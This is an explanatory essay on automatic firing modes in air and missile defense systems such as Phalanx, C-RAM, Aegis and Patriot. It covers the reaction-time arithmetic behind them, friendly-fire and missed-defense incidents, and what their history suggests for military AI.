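# Automatic Firing Modes in Air and Missile Defense and What They Predict for Military AI

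## What it means to let a weapon fire without approval for each shot

Air and missile defense systems detect aircraft, missiles and other objects flying toward a ship, base or city and try to destroy them before they arrive. Since the 1980s, several militaries have operated systems that select incoming objects and fire at them without a person approving each shot. A crew watches and can stop the firing, but the weapon fires if the crew does nothing.

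Militaries accepted automatic firing mainly because the fastest attacks leave a crew too little time to approve each shot. It is one of the longest-running cases of armed forces letting a machine take the last step before the use of force, which is why people who argue about military AI often discuss it. Most of the public record concerns four American systems.

### The four systems

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun that protects a warship against anti-ship missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defenses. The first one went aboard the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea in 1980, according to the U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021), and the current version can also fire at small boats, helicopters and drones.

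C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) is a land-based version of the Phalanx gun that protects bases. American forces first fielded it during the Iraq war in the 2000s. It fires only at incoming projectiles, a tighter limit than the ship version has. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), tentatively attributes this difference to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing.

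Aegis is the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers. Its computers connect a powerful radar to several kinds of weapon to protect the ship and the carriers it escorts against aircraft, missiles, surface ships and submarines. It first deployed in 1983 aboard USS Ticonderoga (Watermolen, *The shield of the fleet*, 2025).

Patriot is a mobile, ground-based Army system that protects a particular place against aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and tactical ballistic missiles (short-range missiles that follow a mostly unpowered arc to the target). The Army activated its first Patriot battalion in May 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026).

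### From detection to firing

An air defense engagement goes through much the same steps whoever, or whatever, carries them out. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, gives the military names for the whole chain: the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. (Robert Work is a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense.)

A radar detects an object by sending out radio pulses and picking up their echoes. The system combines successive echoes into a track, its running record of one object's position, speed and course. Classification determines what kind of object is being tracked, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and identification determines whose it is. A person or the system then decides whether to fire, and at which track first if there are several. After firing, a person or the system has to assess whether the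 target is destroyed or needs another shot.

What separates the modes of control is how many of these steps the machine performs.

| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Classify | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person, helped by a radio device | Machine, with a person able to check | Machine |
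| Decide to fire | Person | Person | Machine, unless a person stops it |
| Fire | Person | Machine, after approval | Machine |
| Assess | Person | Machine, with a person watching | Machine |

The table simplifies. Real systems mix the columns, and Patriot's crew can set identification to automatic or manual separately from the firing mode.

Firing a shoulder-launched missile is almost purely manual. In the U.S. Army's *FM 44-46* drill, an observer scans the sky, and the gunner sights the aircraft by eye, sends it a radio challenge, keeps it inside a ring in the sight, and either breaks off or fires.

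In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the shot but does not fire until a person approves. Patriot's computers, for example, classify and identify each track and recommend a response, and an operator then decides whether to fire. This is usually called having a human "in the loop".

In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. A person who watches and can intervene is "on the loop". The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an early manual for crews, describes operators in automatic mode as mainly monitoring engagements, though they can override the system and still pick targets by hand.

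Semi-automatic and automatic modes differ chiefly in one row of the table, the decision to fire, which carries most of the moral and legal weight. But even in semi-automatic mode, the machine has already detected, tracked and classified the target, so the person approves a shot based on information the machine assembled. If the computer has wrongly labeled a friendly jet as a missile, the officer's display shows a missile. This matters for understanding the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, and it is a reason not to treat a required button press as independent human judgment.

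People also disagree about how much a person on the loop can do. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) concede that a supervisor may not stop a mistaken first shot, but they argue that the supervisor can still shut the system down before it makes more mistakes, and that people on the same ship or base can physically disable it. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, was more pessimistic. In a 2013 report that they reprint in part, he argued that a machine may act so fast, and on information so hard for the supervisor to access, that the human is effectively out of the loop. Both points can be true, because this kind of supervision limits how long a malfunction lasts but gives much weaker protection to whatever the weapon fires at first.

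Automatic air defense differs from a homing missile because the machine chooses the target. A homing missile steers itself into its target without further instruction, but a person chose that target before launch.

### Telling friend from enemy

Identification is the step that causes the most trouble because its main tool, IFF ("identification friend or foe"), can in practice only confirm friends, as SIPRI points out. IFF equipment sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft should send back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. If there is no reply, the aircraft could be an enemy, an airliner that lacks the military codes, or a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed or holds the wrong code. Close-in guns such as Phalanx commonly operate without IFF.

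In the gunner's drill in the U.S. Army manual, the launcher responds to a challenge with one of four signals, none of which means "enemy": two beeps for a positive friend, one beep for a possible friend, many beeps for an unknown aircraft, and no beep for a malfunction.

A gunner decides whether to shoot at an "unknown" aircraft by combining the beeps with the rules of engagement, the orders on when and against what a unit may use force. For an automatic system, someone has to enter that judgment beforehand as settings. Patriot's software, for instance, sorts aircraft into six labels, from "true friend" to "hostile", using identification criteria that the crew loads before the battle. Crews of many systems also enter the expected flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, which leaves zones where firing is supposed to be safe.

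These measures exist to prevent fratricide, the military term for hitting one's own or allied forces, commonly called "friendly fire." The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), its general manual on air and missile defense, calls the risk "ever present" and gives it as a reason for tight control over who fires at what. It also cites scarce interceptors and the potentially catastrophic result of a failed engagement. These concerns conflict, because strict criteria for firing spare friendly aircraft but let more missiles through, and loose criteria do the reverse. With manual or semi-automatic fire, a person can weigh these risks for each track, while automatic fire requires someone to set the balance in advance for all of them.

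### Capability, mode and authority

Standing engagement authority is permission given in advance for a system to fire at anything that meets set criteria, without approval for each shot. Work explains that this changes the order of events. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating the weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. People still exercise judgment, but they do so earlier and about a category of objects in a certain place and period. An error in the criteria will therefore affect every track that fits them.

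Public discussion often confuses three questions about such a weapon: what the machine can do, which mode the crew has switched on, and who has the legal authority to fire. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

Patriot can still run an entire engagement by itself, but the U.S. Army no longer uses the automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, the Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026. Listing Patriot as an autonomous weapon is therefore accurate about its capability but misrepresents how the Army, its largest user, says it operates the system. The gap between capability and use is smaller for Aegis. Any crew can use its full automatic mode, but SIPRI found that the mode is only for self-defense against anti-ship cruise missiles, although the system as a whole can also attack.

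Permission to change the firing mode is also separate from the act of changing it. In the 1987 Patriot manual, the two operators select the mode at their consoles, but they follow their unit's standing procedures, so the decision about when to switch comes from higher up.

Under the U.S. Army's 2020 manual, an Army commander commands the air defense unit, but a different officer, the area air defense commander, controls its fire and sets the rules of engagement for the whole theater, because missiles fly through airspace that every service shares. When an air battle intensifies, a commander may delegate the authority to engage as far down as the leader of a single team with a truck-mounted launcher. Commanders remain responsible for what their subordinates do with that authority.

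Under that last rule, a commander who permits the automatic mode has used engagement authority in advance and remains accountable for each shot that follows. The doctrine thus makes clear who is responsible. It is harder to determine whether that person could have foreseen a particular shot, especially as the criteria get broader.

### How many countries have such systems

The most quoted figure comes from Scharre and Horowitz, who in 2015 counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can select and fire at targets under human supervision. They counted 25 navies with Phalanx. In 2017, SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with "automatic" air defense systems, 63 of which had more than one type.

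SIPRI counted 89 countries, compared with 30 in the 2015 count two years earlier, because it used much broader criteria. Its map covers countries with automatic or semi-automatic systems, and its dataset includes systems as old as the S-75 Dvina, a Soviet missile system from 1957. The 2015 count was narrower on air defense but broader in other ways, because it included devices that shoot down rockets aimed at tanks and countries that only had a system in development. SIPRI counted the tank devices separately and found them in 10 countries. The figure of 30 is therefore the better guide to how many states had something like an automatic mode in the mid-2010s, while 89 shows how widely the underlying technology has spread.

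Both figures are now about a decade old, and sales have continued. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed 19 foreign governments that have acquired Patriot or for which the State Department has proposed a sale, with some deliveries still pending. The U.S. Army has 15 active Patriot battalions and plans to add three. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) lists 84 American ships with Aegis, in an undated tally apparently from about 2017.

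These counts cover capability, not how often crews turn on the automatic mode or what orders govern its use. SIPRI concluded that different systems seem to operate under different rules of engagement, but found too little information to compare them in detail. It could only presume that close-in guns normally run with a human on the loop, because they are the last line of defense, while crews of longer-range systems choose the mode to suit the threat. It is unknown how many states have granted standing engagement authority, or on what terms.

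### What the record might predict

The practice is old and fairly common, but it has stayed narrow. As Scharre and Horowitz describe it, militaries have used these systems to protect ships, vehicles and bases with people in them. The targets are missiles, rockets and aircraft, never individual people on the ground, and human supervisors are nearby. Even critics of autonomous weapons treat this use as a special case. The Dutch peace organization PAX says in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that early systems such as Phalanx raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer ones do.

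Outside that setting, the United States has sometimes declined to field weapons that fire without approval for each shot. After the 1991 Gulf War, it developed LOCAAS, a small missile that could search about 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack what it found. The missile passed its tests, but according to Work, defense leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high.

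ARI, an American AI policy group, argued in April 2026 that autonomy in lethal systems is "a half-century-old reality" and that the new element is machine learning. Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can work out after an accident why the system fired. A machine-learning system learns its rules from training data, and its behavior becomes hard to predict when conditions differ from that data. ARI worries that militaries will move this less predictable software from air defense into cities and ground combat.

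The same forty-year record can therefore support opposite forecasts. It may show that militaries will give AI wider authority to use force, or only that they will let a weapon fire without approval for each shot in one unusual setting.

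## Why air defense was automated first

A sea-skimming missile can hit a ship less than 90 seconds after coming within range of the ship's radar. Much of that time goes to steps that the crew cannot speed up by thinking faster.

### The time budget

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. The distance at which it emerges, the radar horizon, is roughly

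d ≈ 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

where d is in kilometers, and h1 and h2 are the heights of the antenna and the missile in meters. The formula comes from geometry. From a height h, the line of sight touches the Earth's surface at a distance of √(2rh), where r is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downward, which engineers allow for by using a radius one third larger than the real one. That gives about 4.12√h kilometers for the antenna, and the same calculation for the missile supplies the second term.

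With an antenna 16 m above the water and a missile at 4 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or about 25 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 82 seconds, and one flying at 900 m/s covers it in about 27 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of this time to decide. The radar needs several echoes to form a track, the launcher has to fire, and the interceptor has to reach the missile at a safe distance from the ship. Suppose that tracking and classification take 10 seconds and the launch takes 3, that the interceptor averages 600 m/s, and that it has to hit the missile at least 5 km away. These are round numbers for illustration and don't describe a real system. The slower missile reaches the 5 km mark after 66 seconds. Tracking, classification, launch and 8 seconds of interceptor flight take 21 seconds, which leaves about 45 seconds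 for a person to decide. The faster missile reaches the mark after 22 seconds, which leaves less than one second.

Forty-four seconds may be enough for one missile, but a careful crew would also want time to check whether the first shot worked and to fire again if it missed. If that check takes 5 seconds, the first interception has to happen about 10 km out, which cuts the time for the decision to about 20 seconds.

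Mortar rounds leave little time to respond because their flight is short. Ignoring air resistance, a round fired at 45 degrees stays in the air for √(2x/g) seconds, where x is the range in meters and g is 9.81. From 4 km away, that is 29 seconds. Suppose detection and tracking take 10 seconds, the gun needs 4 seconds to turn, fire and get its shots to the round, and the round has to burst 5 seconds before landing. A person then has 10 seconds to decide whether to fire. From 2 km away, the person has about one second.

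A ballistic missile with a range of 300 km flies for about four minutes, but the defenders' radar may cover only the end of the flight. The missile comes down at roughly 1,700 m/s, so a radar that detects it 100 km away gives 59 seconds of warning. If the interceptor has to hit it 20 km out and averages 1,000 m/s, the defenders have about 14 seconds to launch it. American Patriot crews faced this problem in 2025, when they defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against short- and medium-range missiles.

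| Threat | Detection to impact | Too late to intercept | Tracking, launch and interceptor flight | Left for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | 82 s | Last 17 s | 21 s | 44 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, 900 m/s | 27 s | Last 6 s | 21 s | Under 1 s |
| Mortar round from 4 km | 29 s | Last 5 s | 14 s | 10 s |
| Ballistic missile, 300 km range | 59 s | Last 12 s | 33 s | 14 s |

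These limits depend on the sensors as well as the threat. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 m could, by the horizon formula, detect the sea-skimming missile from about 400 km away, which gives 22 minutes of warning at the slower speed. But a ship cannot count on having such an aircraft overhead, and a radar looking down has to distinguish a small missile from the waves' reflections.

The last line of defense has the least time to respond. Phalanx destroys missiles that come within about a mile of the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. A missile at 300 m/s crosses that mile in about 5 seconds, and one at 900 m/s in less than 2. A person can give permission to fire before the missile comes within range, but can hardly study its track and approve the shot in those few seconds.

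### Saturation

An attacker can further reduce the time for each decision by firing many missiles at once. If ten of the slower missiles appear together and one officer approves each shot in turn, the 44 seconds become about 4.4 seconds per missile. An officer who needs 10 seconds to judge a track will judge only four of the ten before it is too late to fire at the rest.

Spacing the missiles out helps less than one might expect. If a new one appears every 5 seconds and each decision still takes 10, the officer handles the first with time to spare but falls 5 seconds further behind with each later one, and is too late for the eighth.

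*Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2023) lists decision time and the number of simultaneous threats among the factors that set the timeline of an engagement. It divides the kill chain into 28 functions, one of which is working out how much time is available. Besides making decisions, the crew has to rank the threats, choose weapons and check the rules of engagement.

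More officers could share the work, though they would have to avoid firing at the same missile while ignoring another. One officer could also approve all ten shots with a single order. That would save time, but the officer would be approving a group of tracks because they look alike, without judging each one. This is close to standing engagement authority. The main difference is that the officer has seen the missiles on the screen, while a commander who switches on an automatic mode has to describe them in advance.

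### From kamikazes to sea-skimming missiles

The U.S. Navy met an early version of this problem in 1945, when Japanese pilots deliberately crashed their aircraft into ships off Okinawa, often in massed raids. Driving a pilot off course was not enough, because the aircraft was the weapon and could come back. Sailors tracked the raids largely by hand, plotting radar reports on boards and passing them on by voice, and a big raid could overwhelm them. The Navy posted destroyers with radar far from the main fleet to get earlier warning, and these "radar pickets" took heavy losses.

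After the war, computers took over the plotting. From 1958 the United States operated SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network that fed reports from radars across the continent into large computers, which combined them into tracks and calculated how fighters and missiles could intercept Soviet bombers. Operators still identified aircraft and assigned weapons to them, which was possible because bombers were slow. Long-range nuclear missiles were too fast for this, so Safeguard, the American defense against them in the 1970s, left much more of the engagement to computers.

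At sea, Aegis grew out of a study that Navy Secretary Paul Nitze commissioned in 1964. The study group reported in mid-1965, and its findings led to a short list of measurable design goals, including fast reaction, high firepower and resistance to jamming (Foard, 2000, *Theater Air Defense Cornerstones*). In the 1970s navies began to buy sea-skimming missiles such as the French Exocet, which flies a few meters above the waves. The 25 km horizon then became a practical problem for every warship without air cover.

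### Three ships that did not fire

The British destroyer HMS Sheffield was the first of three warships hit by missiles that their crews never fired at. On May 4, 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine aircraft struck it with an Exocet missile. Twenty people died and 26 were injured, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament.

Sheffield had no automatic gun. Its main air defense weapon was Sea Dart, a missile that needed a separate radar to lock on to the target. STRASAM's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War* retells a 2006 statement by Nick Batho, the ship's air defense officer. Batho was away from the operations room when another ship reported the attacking aircraft's radar. By the time he got back, the crew was trying and failing to lock on. He also held back the ship's chaff, clouds of metal strips that decoy a missile's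 radar, partly because the ship had only enough rockets for three full patterns.

Batho was expecting bombs. Intelligence reports said Argentina had not yet managed to fit Exocets to these aircraft, and earlier detections of their radar had all turned out to be friendly Sea Harriers. After a Royal Navy board of inquiry, the fleet's commander decided not to discipline anyone. Batho called leaving the operations room a serious error of judgment but thought staying might not have changed the outcome. Automatic permission to fire would not have helped by itself, because Sea Dart had no lock on a target.

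The American frigate USS Stark did have Phalanx when an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocets at it in the Persian Gulf on May 17, 1987. The attack killed 37 of its crew. The formal investigation, released by the U.S. Navy (2018), found that Phalanx was in stand-by throughout the attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet about 19 minutes before the first hit without telling the officers in charge, and the weapons control officer's position was also empty. The ship fired no weapons or decoys.

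The crew had plenty of warning about the aircraft. An American radar plane had been reporting it for about an hour, and Stark's radar picked it up at 8:58 p.m. At about 9:03 a radar operator asked to send a radio warning, but the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defense on that watch, answered "No, wait". The fighter turned toward the ship at about 9:05, but nobody noticed at first. It launched the first missile at about 9:07, from 22.5 nautical miles (42 km) away according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. A lookout saw the missile coming and called out a warning, which never reached the tactical action officer. The missile hit at about 9:09.

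Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The investigation found the gun in stand-by, not manual, but the worry was reasonable in a crowded gulf where Iraqi aircraft flew past American ships every day. False alarms also played a part. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that one operator had turned off the audible missile warning because it sounded too easily.

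It is uncertain whether automatic fire would have saved the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute argues that Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if it had been in automatic and the ship had turned side-on to the attack. But the missiles came in near the edge of the gun's field of fire and may have flown along its blind zone. The gun had also intermittently failed one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it since March 22. Simpler precautions had been enough three days earlier, when an Iraqi fighter approached the destroyer USS Coontz. That crew radioed the pilot at 39 miles, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear and put a missile on the launcher, and the pilot never turned toward the ship.

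The clearest case of people leaving an automatic defense off is that of INS Hanit, an Israeli warship that Hezbollah hit with a C-802 missile off Lebanon on July 14, 2006, killing four sailors. Hanit carried Barak short-range interceptor missiles. The navy initially said it had chosen not to activate the ship's automatic interception system because many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby and it knew of no missile threat (Greenberg, *Inquiry*).

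The military inquiry that followed found that an officer had switched off some of the defenses about an hour before the attack without telling the captain, according to Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*. The crew had also failed to tell the captain about a fault in one of the main radars. The navy had held information since 2003 suggesting that Hezbollah might have such missiles, and an officer had raised the possibility that morning, but the navy's general assessment was that there was no threat. The Jerusalem Post's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers* reported that the officer who had deactivated Barak was later removed from the post by the navy.

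Here too, people disagreed about whether the defenses would have worked. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship* repeats a trade-press claim that Barak succeeded in more than 95 percent of interceptions in simulations and live tests. The head of the Israeli navy said that the missile would have hit even with the systems on, and that two other ships nearby had mistaken it for an Israeli aircraft. If they did, an automatic system could have made the same mistake and held fire, depending on how it identified targets.

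### Two kinds of error

Failing to shoot at a real attack is as much an error as shooting at the wrong aircraft. Brindel and the Israeli navy both cited the risk to harmless aircraft as a reason to keep an automatic mode off, and both lost sailors to missiles. A fair assessment of automatic fire has to count both the 61 deaths on these three ships and the friendly and civilian aircraft that air defenses have shot down by mistake.

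The three cases are still weaker evidence for automatic fire than the arithmetic is. The crews were unready because they did not expect a missile, and none of them ran out of time waiting for approval to fire at one they had properly tracked. An automatic mode does not fix that lack of readiness, since someone has to expect an attack to switch it on.

Time pressure explains why militaries accepted automatic fire against missiles and mortar rounds, but it justifies automatic fire only against targets that leave a crew very little time. Stark's crew had about two minutes to deal with the first missile, but they had tracked the aircraft that launched it on their own radar for nine minutes before it fired. An airliner at 9,000 m would come over the same ship's radar horizon about 400 km away, nearly half an hour before it could pass overhead. A crew with that much time to identify an aircraft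 has little reason to let a machine decide whether to shoot it down.

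## Phalanx and C-RAM: guns that search, aim and fire by themselves

Phalanx, a warship's last defense against missiles, combines two radars and a six-barreled gun on one mount, and a computer controls them from search to cease-fire. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a reference page on naval guns, the early versions had no link to the ship's other self-defense systems, so a crew that recognized a friendly aircraft by other means had to intervene using the gun's own controls.

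### From search to cease-fire

The search radar sweeps the sky around the ship, and since 1988 it has covered everything from the horizon to straight overhead. When it detects an object, the computer works out its range, direction and speed, then applies a few tests. The object must be approaching on a course that threatens the ship, and its speed must fall between a minimum, which excludes birds and other slow objects, and a maximum.

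A simple version of the course test extends the object's present path in a straight line and calculates how far from the ship it would pass:

d = R sin θ

where R is the range and θ is the angle between the object's heading and the direct line to the ship. At 5 km, an object heading 2 degrees off that line would pass about 175 m from the ship, and one heading 10 degrees off would pass about 870 m away. The real thresholds are secret, and the real test also has to allow for missiles that turn. But any test of this kind has the same weakness: an aircraft that flies straight over the ship passes it as easily as a missile does.

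If several objects pass, the computer ranks them. The distances involved leave very little time. NavWeaps reports that the 1988 version ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 m and engages at about 3,600 m, while the gun's maximum effective range is about 1,490 m.

| Point in the engagement | Distance from the ship | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer ranks the threats | 9,100 m | 30 s | 10 s |
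| Engagement begins | 3,600 m | 12 s | 4 s |
| Maximum effective range | 1,490 m | 5 s | Under 2 s |

Against the faster missile, then, the system has about six seconds between ranking the threat and engaging it.

A second radar with a more precise beam now tracks the target, and the computer aims the gun ahead of the target. The rounds leave the barrel at 1,113 m/s. Even without slowing down, they would need 1.3 seconds to cover 1,490 m, and a missile flying at 300 m/s moves about 400 m in that time.

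At that distance, if the gun points 2 milliradians (about a tenth of a degree) to one side, the rounds pass 3 m from their target, and an Exocet missile is only about 35 cm across. Phalanx corrects such errors through "closed-loop spotting". The tracking radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the computer measures the angle between them and shifts the aim by that amount in the opposite direction. It repeats the correction while the gun fires.

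The first version fired 3,000 rounds a minute and later ones fire up to 4,500, or 75 a second. At that rate a magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 20 seconds. The computer also stops the gun once it assesses that the target is destroyed, then moves to the next threat.

In 1975 the Navy mounted a prototype Phalanx on an empty destroyer and fired several kinds of missile at it, and the gun destroyed all of them before they reached the ship. Keeping the guns working at sea was harder. According to Navy records, Phalanx was available only 72 to 81 percent of the time in fiscal years 1997 to 1999.

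### What the crew controls

Phalanx has two main firing modes. In automatic mode, the computer carries out every step from search to firing. In manual mode, it still searches, tracks, evaluates and recommends firing, but an operator must press the button to fire. The mode sailors call "manual" would therefore be called semi-automatic on other systems. The gun can also be left in standby, as it was aboard USS Stark.

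The crew chooses the mode and the speed limits in advance, and cutouts stop the gun from firing into its own ship's structure. The cutouts don't protect another ship behind the target.

Operators can work the gun from a panel near the mount or from a remote panel in the combat information center, where officers run the ship's defense. They can override the gun to break off an engagement, but the gun's first version could fire bursts of 60 or 100 rounds. These bursts last only 1.2 or 2 seconds, so they are probably over before anyone can react.

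The automatic sequence does not identify whose aircraft or missile the target is. It tests only the target's motion, and the gun commonly operates without IFF. Scharre and Horowitz distinguish how complex a machine is from how much it may do without a person. Phalanx applies fairly simple tests, yet in automatic mode it fires without a person's approval.

A newer version, in service since around 2000, added an infrared camera. The Navy uses this version to fire at small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft, and for these targets an operator has to be in the loop. The gun can still fire automatically at missiles and fast aircraft, so the level of human control depends on the target. Slow targets leave time for a person to look at them, and they are also the most likely to turn out to be fishing boats or friendly helicopters.

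### Four accidents at sea

The first of the four happened in October 1989, during a gunnery exercise by the amphibious ships USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia. Rounds or fragments from El Paso's Phalanx struck Iwo Jima, killing its navigator and injuring another sailor. In the usual account, the gun hit a target drone and then fired again as the wreck fell toward the sea, with Iwo Jima in the line of fire.

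If that is right, the machine probably worked as designed. A falling drone can still be closing on the ship at high speed, and the computer had no way to check whether another ship was behind the drone. The procedure failed because it allowed two ships to be positioned where a second burst could hit one of them.

The second accident happened in combat on February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, while the frigate USS Jarrett was escorting the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. Missouri launched chaff, and Jarrett's Phalanx fired at it. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that about four rounds hit the battleship. One went through the outer metal and a guest cabin but injured nobody.

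Two accounts disagree about whether the accident happened during a missile attack. The Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* places it during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* says that attack came before dawn and that Jarrett's gun did not fire because the missile was out of range. It places the accident that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. Another British destroyer saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned of a probable missile, and Missouri launched its chaff in response. The second account is more detailed and explains why the gun fired at chaff with no missile nearby, but both say Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode.

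The Department of Defense says the gun malfunctioned, but doesn't identify the fault. A malfunction is plausible because chaff soon slows and drifts with the wind, so a working speed test should reject it. But the crew had also left the gun in automatic with a battleship two or three miles away and in its possible line of fire. If the afternoon account is correct, the gun's error came after people had mistaken smoke for a missile launch.

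The other two accidents involved aircraft towing targets. In these exercises, an aircraft flies over the ship pulling a target on a long cable, and the gun should fire only after the aircraft has passed. The aircraft approaches on nearly the same course as the target and arrives first, so a computer that ranks threats by their motion rates the aircraft as more urgent.

On September 17, 1994, the Taiwanese frigate Cheng Kung shot down a civilian Learjet that was towing a target during an exercise rehearsal, killing all four people aboard. The gun opened fire 3.9 seconds before the jet would have passed overhead. The jet was about 20 seconds behind schedule, and its operator had shortened the tow cable to 10,000 feet because of nearby mountains. At 250 knots, the target followed 24 seconds behind the jet, instead of the usual 31 or more.

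Taiwan's defense ministry found a series of human errors. The captain had assigned no lookout to watch the jet, and the missile officer, who should have checked what the gun's radar was tracking, was helping to navigate instead. The ship's controller told the pilot to prepare, the pilot answered "OK, ready", and the weapons officer took that as clearance to fire. The ministry also found that the captain had ordered automatic engagement for fear of firing too late. The crew was not using the remote panel, so the captain could not use its button to disengage the gun.

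The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, later criticized the crew for resorting to manual control, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's finding about the mode. In both accounts, people removed several of the checks that should have protected the jet, then allowed the gun to fire even though it could not distinguish the jet from the target.

Much the same mistake happened less than two years later. On June 4, 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder that was towing a target in a multinational exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. Both aviators ejected, and Yugiri's crew rescued them.

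An early report in The Virginian-Pilot, *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996), quoted a Japanese navy official who thought a mechanical problem might be responsible. Japan and the United States stopped firing live ammunition from the ships while they investigated. Japan's naval chief then blamed the crew, according to Aviation Week's *FRIENDLY-FIRE PROBE CONTINUES*. That October, the Japanese inquiry also blamed the crew. It found that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996).

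The crew's margin for error is unclear because accounts of the tow cable's length differ. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese defense official said 100 m. At the 340 knots the article gives for the jet's speed, the gap would be 23 seconds at the longer distance and 0.6 seconds at the shorter. The longer distance is much more believable, since nobody would plan to fire 50 rounds a second at something 100 m behind a crewed aircraft. With 23 seconds available, waiting for the pilot to confirm that the jet had passed would have prevented the accident.

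The Yugiri incident is a poor example of machine failure, although it is often listed as one, because a person gave the order to fire. The automation still mattered, because a gunner aiming by eye in clear weather would have had a good chance of noticing that the target was a crewed aircraft.

All five deaths in these accidents happened in exercises. That may be because navies seldom fire these guns in combat, but exercises also deliberately bring friendly ships and aircraft into places where operators would expect only enemies in a war. The motion tests can reasonably replace identification only when nothing friendly is likely to be flying fast toward the ship.

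### The gun at Lohatla

A deadlier accident than any of these four involved a different weapon. On October 12, 2007, at the South African army's training ground at Lohatla, an Oerlikon 35-millimeter anti-aircraft gun swung around during a live-fire exercise and fired along a line of neighboring guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen.

The South African military inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, reportedly a small broken pin that let the gun swing out of control. By then the story had spread that a robot cannon had fired on its own side. A computer and a separate radar could aim the gun, and early press coverage had raised the possibility of a software fault.

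A mechanical failure fits what happened better than a targeting error does. The neighboring crews were standing still on the ground, and no air defense computer should have classified them as aircraft. They were hit because the barrels swept across them while the gun was firing. The pattern of damage does not rule out a software fault, which could also have turned the gun. Either way, Lohatla is weak evidence about letting computers select targets. It shows more directly that powered guns with live ammunition need a solid physical stop to keep the barrels inside a safe arc.

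### Phalanx in combat

Until January 30, 2024, Phalanx had almost no public combat record to set against its accidents. That day the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, fired a cruise missile toward the Red Sea. American officials told reporters that the missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. American ships had usually stopped such missiles at eight miles or more.

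At that distance the crew had only seconds left, so they must already have had the gun ready. The Navy does not appear to have said whether the gun fired automatically or an operator pressed the button. The episode shows that the gun can work against a real attack and that a modern destroyer can still need it, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it would work.

### Moving the gun ashore

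The land version came about because insurgents in Iraq were firing mortars and rockets into American bases. In 2004 the Army's chief of staff, Peter Schoomaker, asked for a better defense, and the first two C-RAM systems arrived in Iraq in May 2005, according to NavWeaps.

A mortar round is in one respect an easier target than a missile, because after launch it has no engine and cannot turn. Gravity and air resistance determine its path, so the computer can predict where it will be several seconds later. The gun has to aim at that future position because its shells take time to arrive. NavWeaps gives a flight time of 3.69 seconds to 2,000 m for one type of C-RAM shell. A mortar round fired from 4 km away falls at up to about 200 m/s, so it can move up to about 700 m in that time.

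The arc also helps with classification. Airplanes and helicopters do not normally follow such a path, so a computer that fires only at objects that do is unlikely to target an aircraft. The motion tests can define the threat much more exactly on land than on a ship, where almost anything fast that is coming closer passes them.

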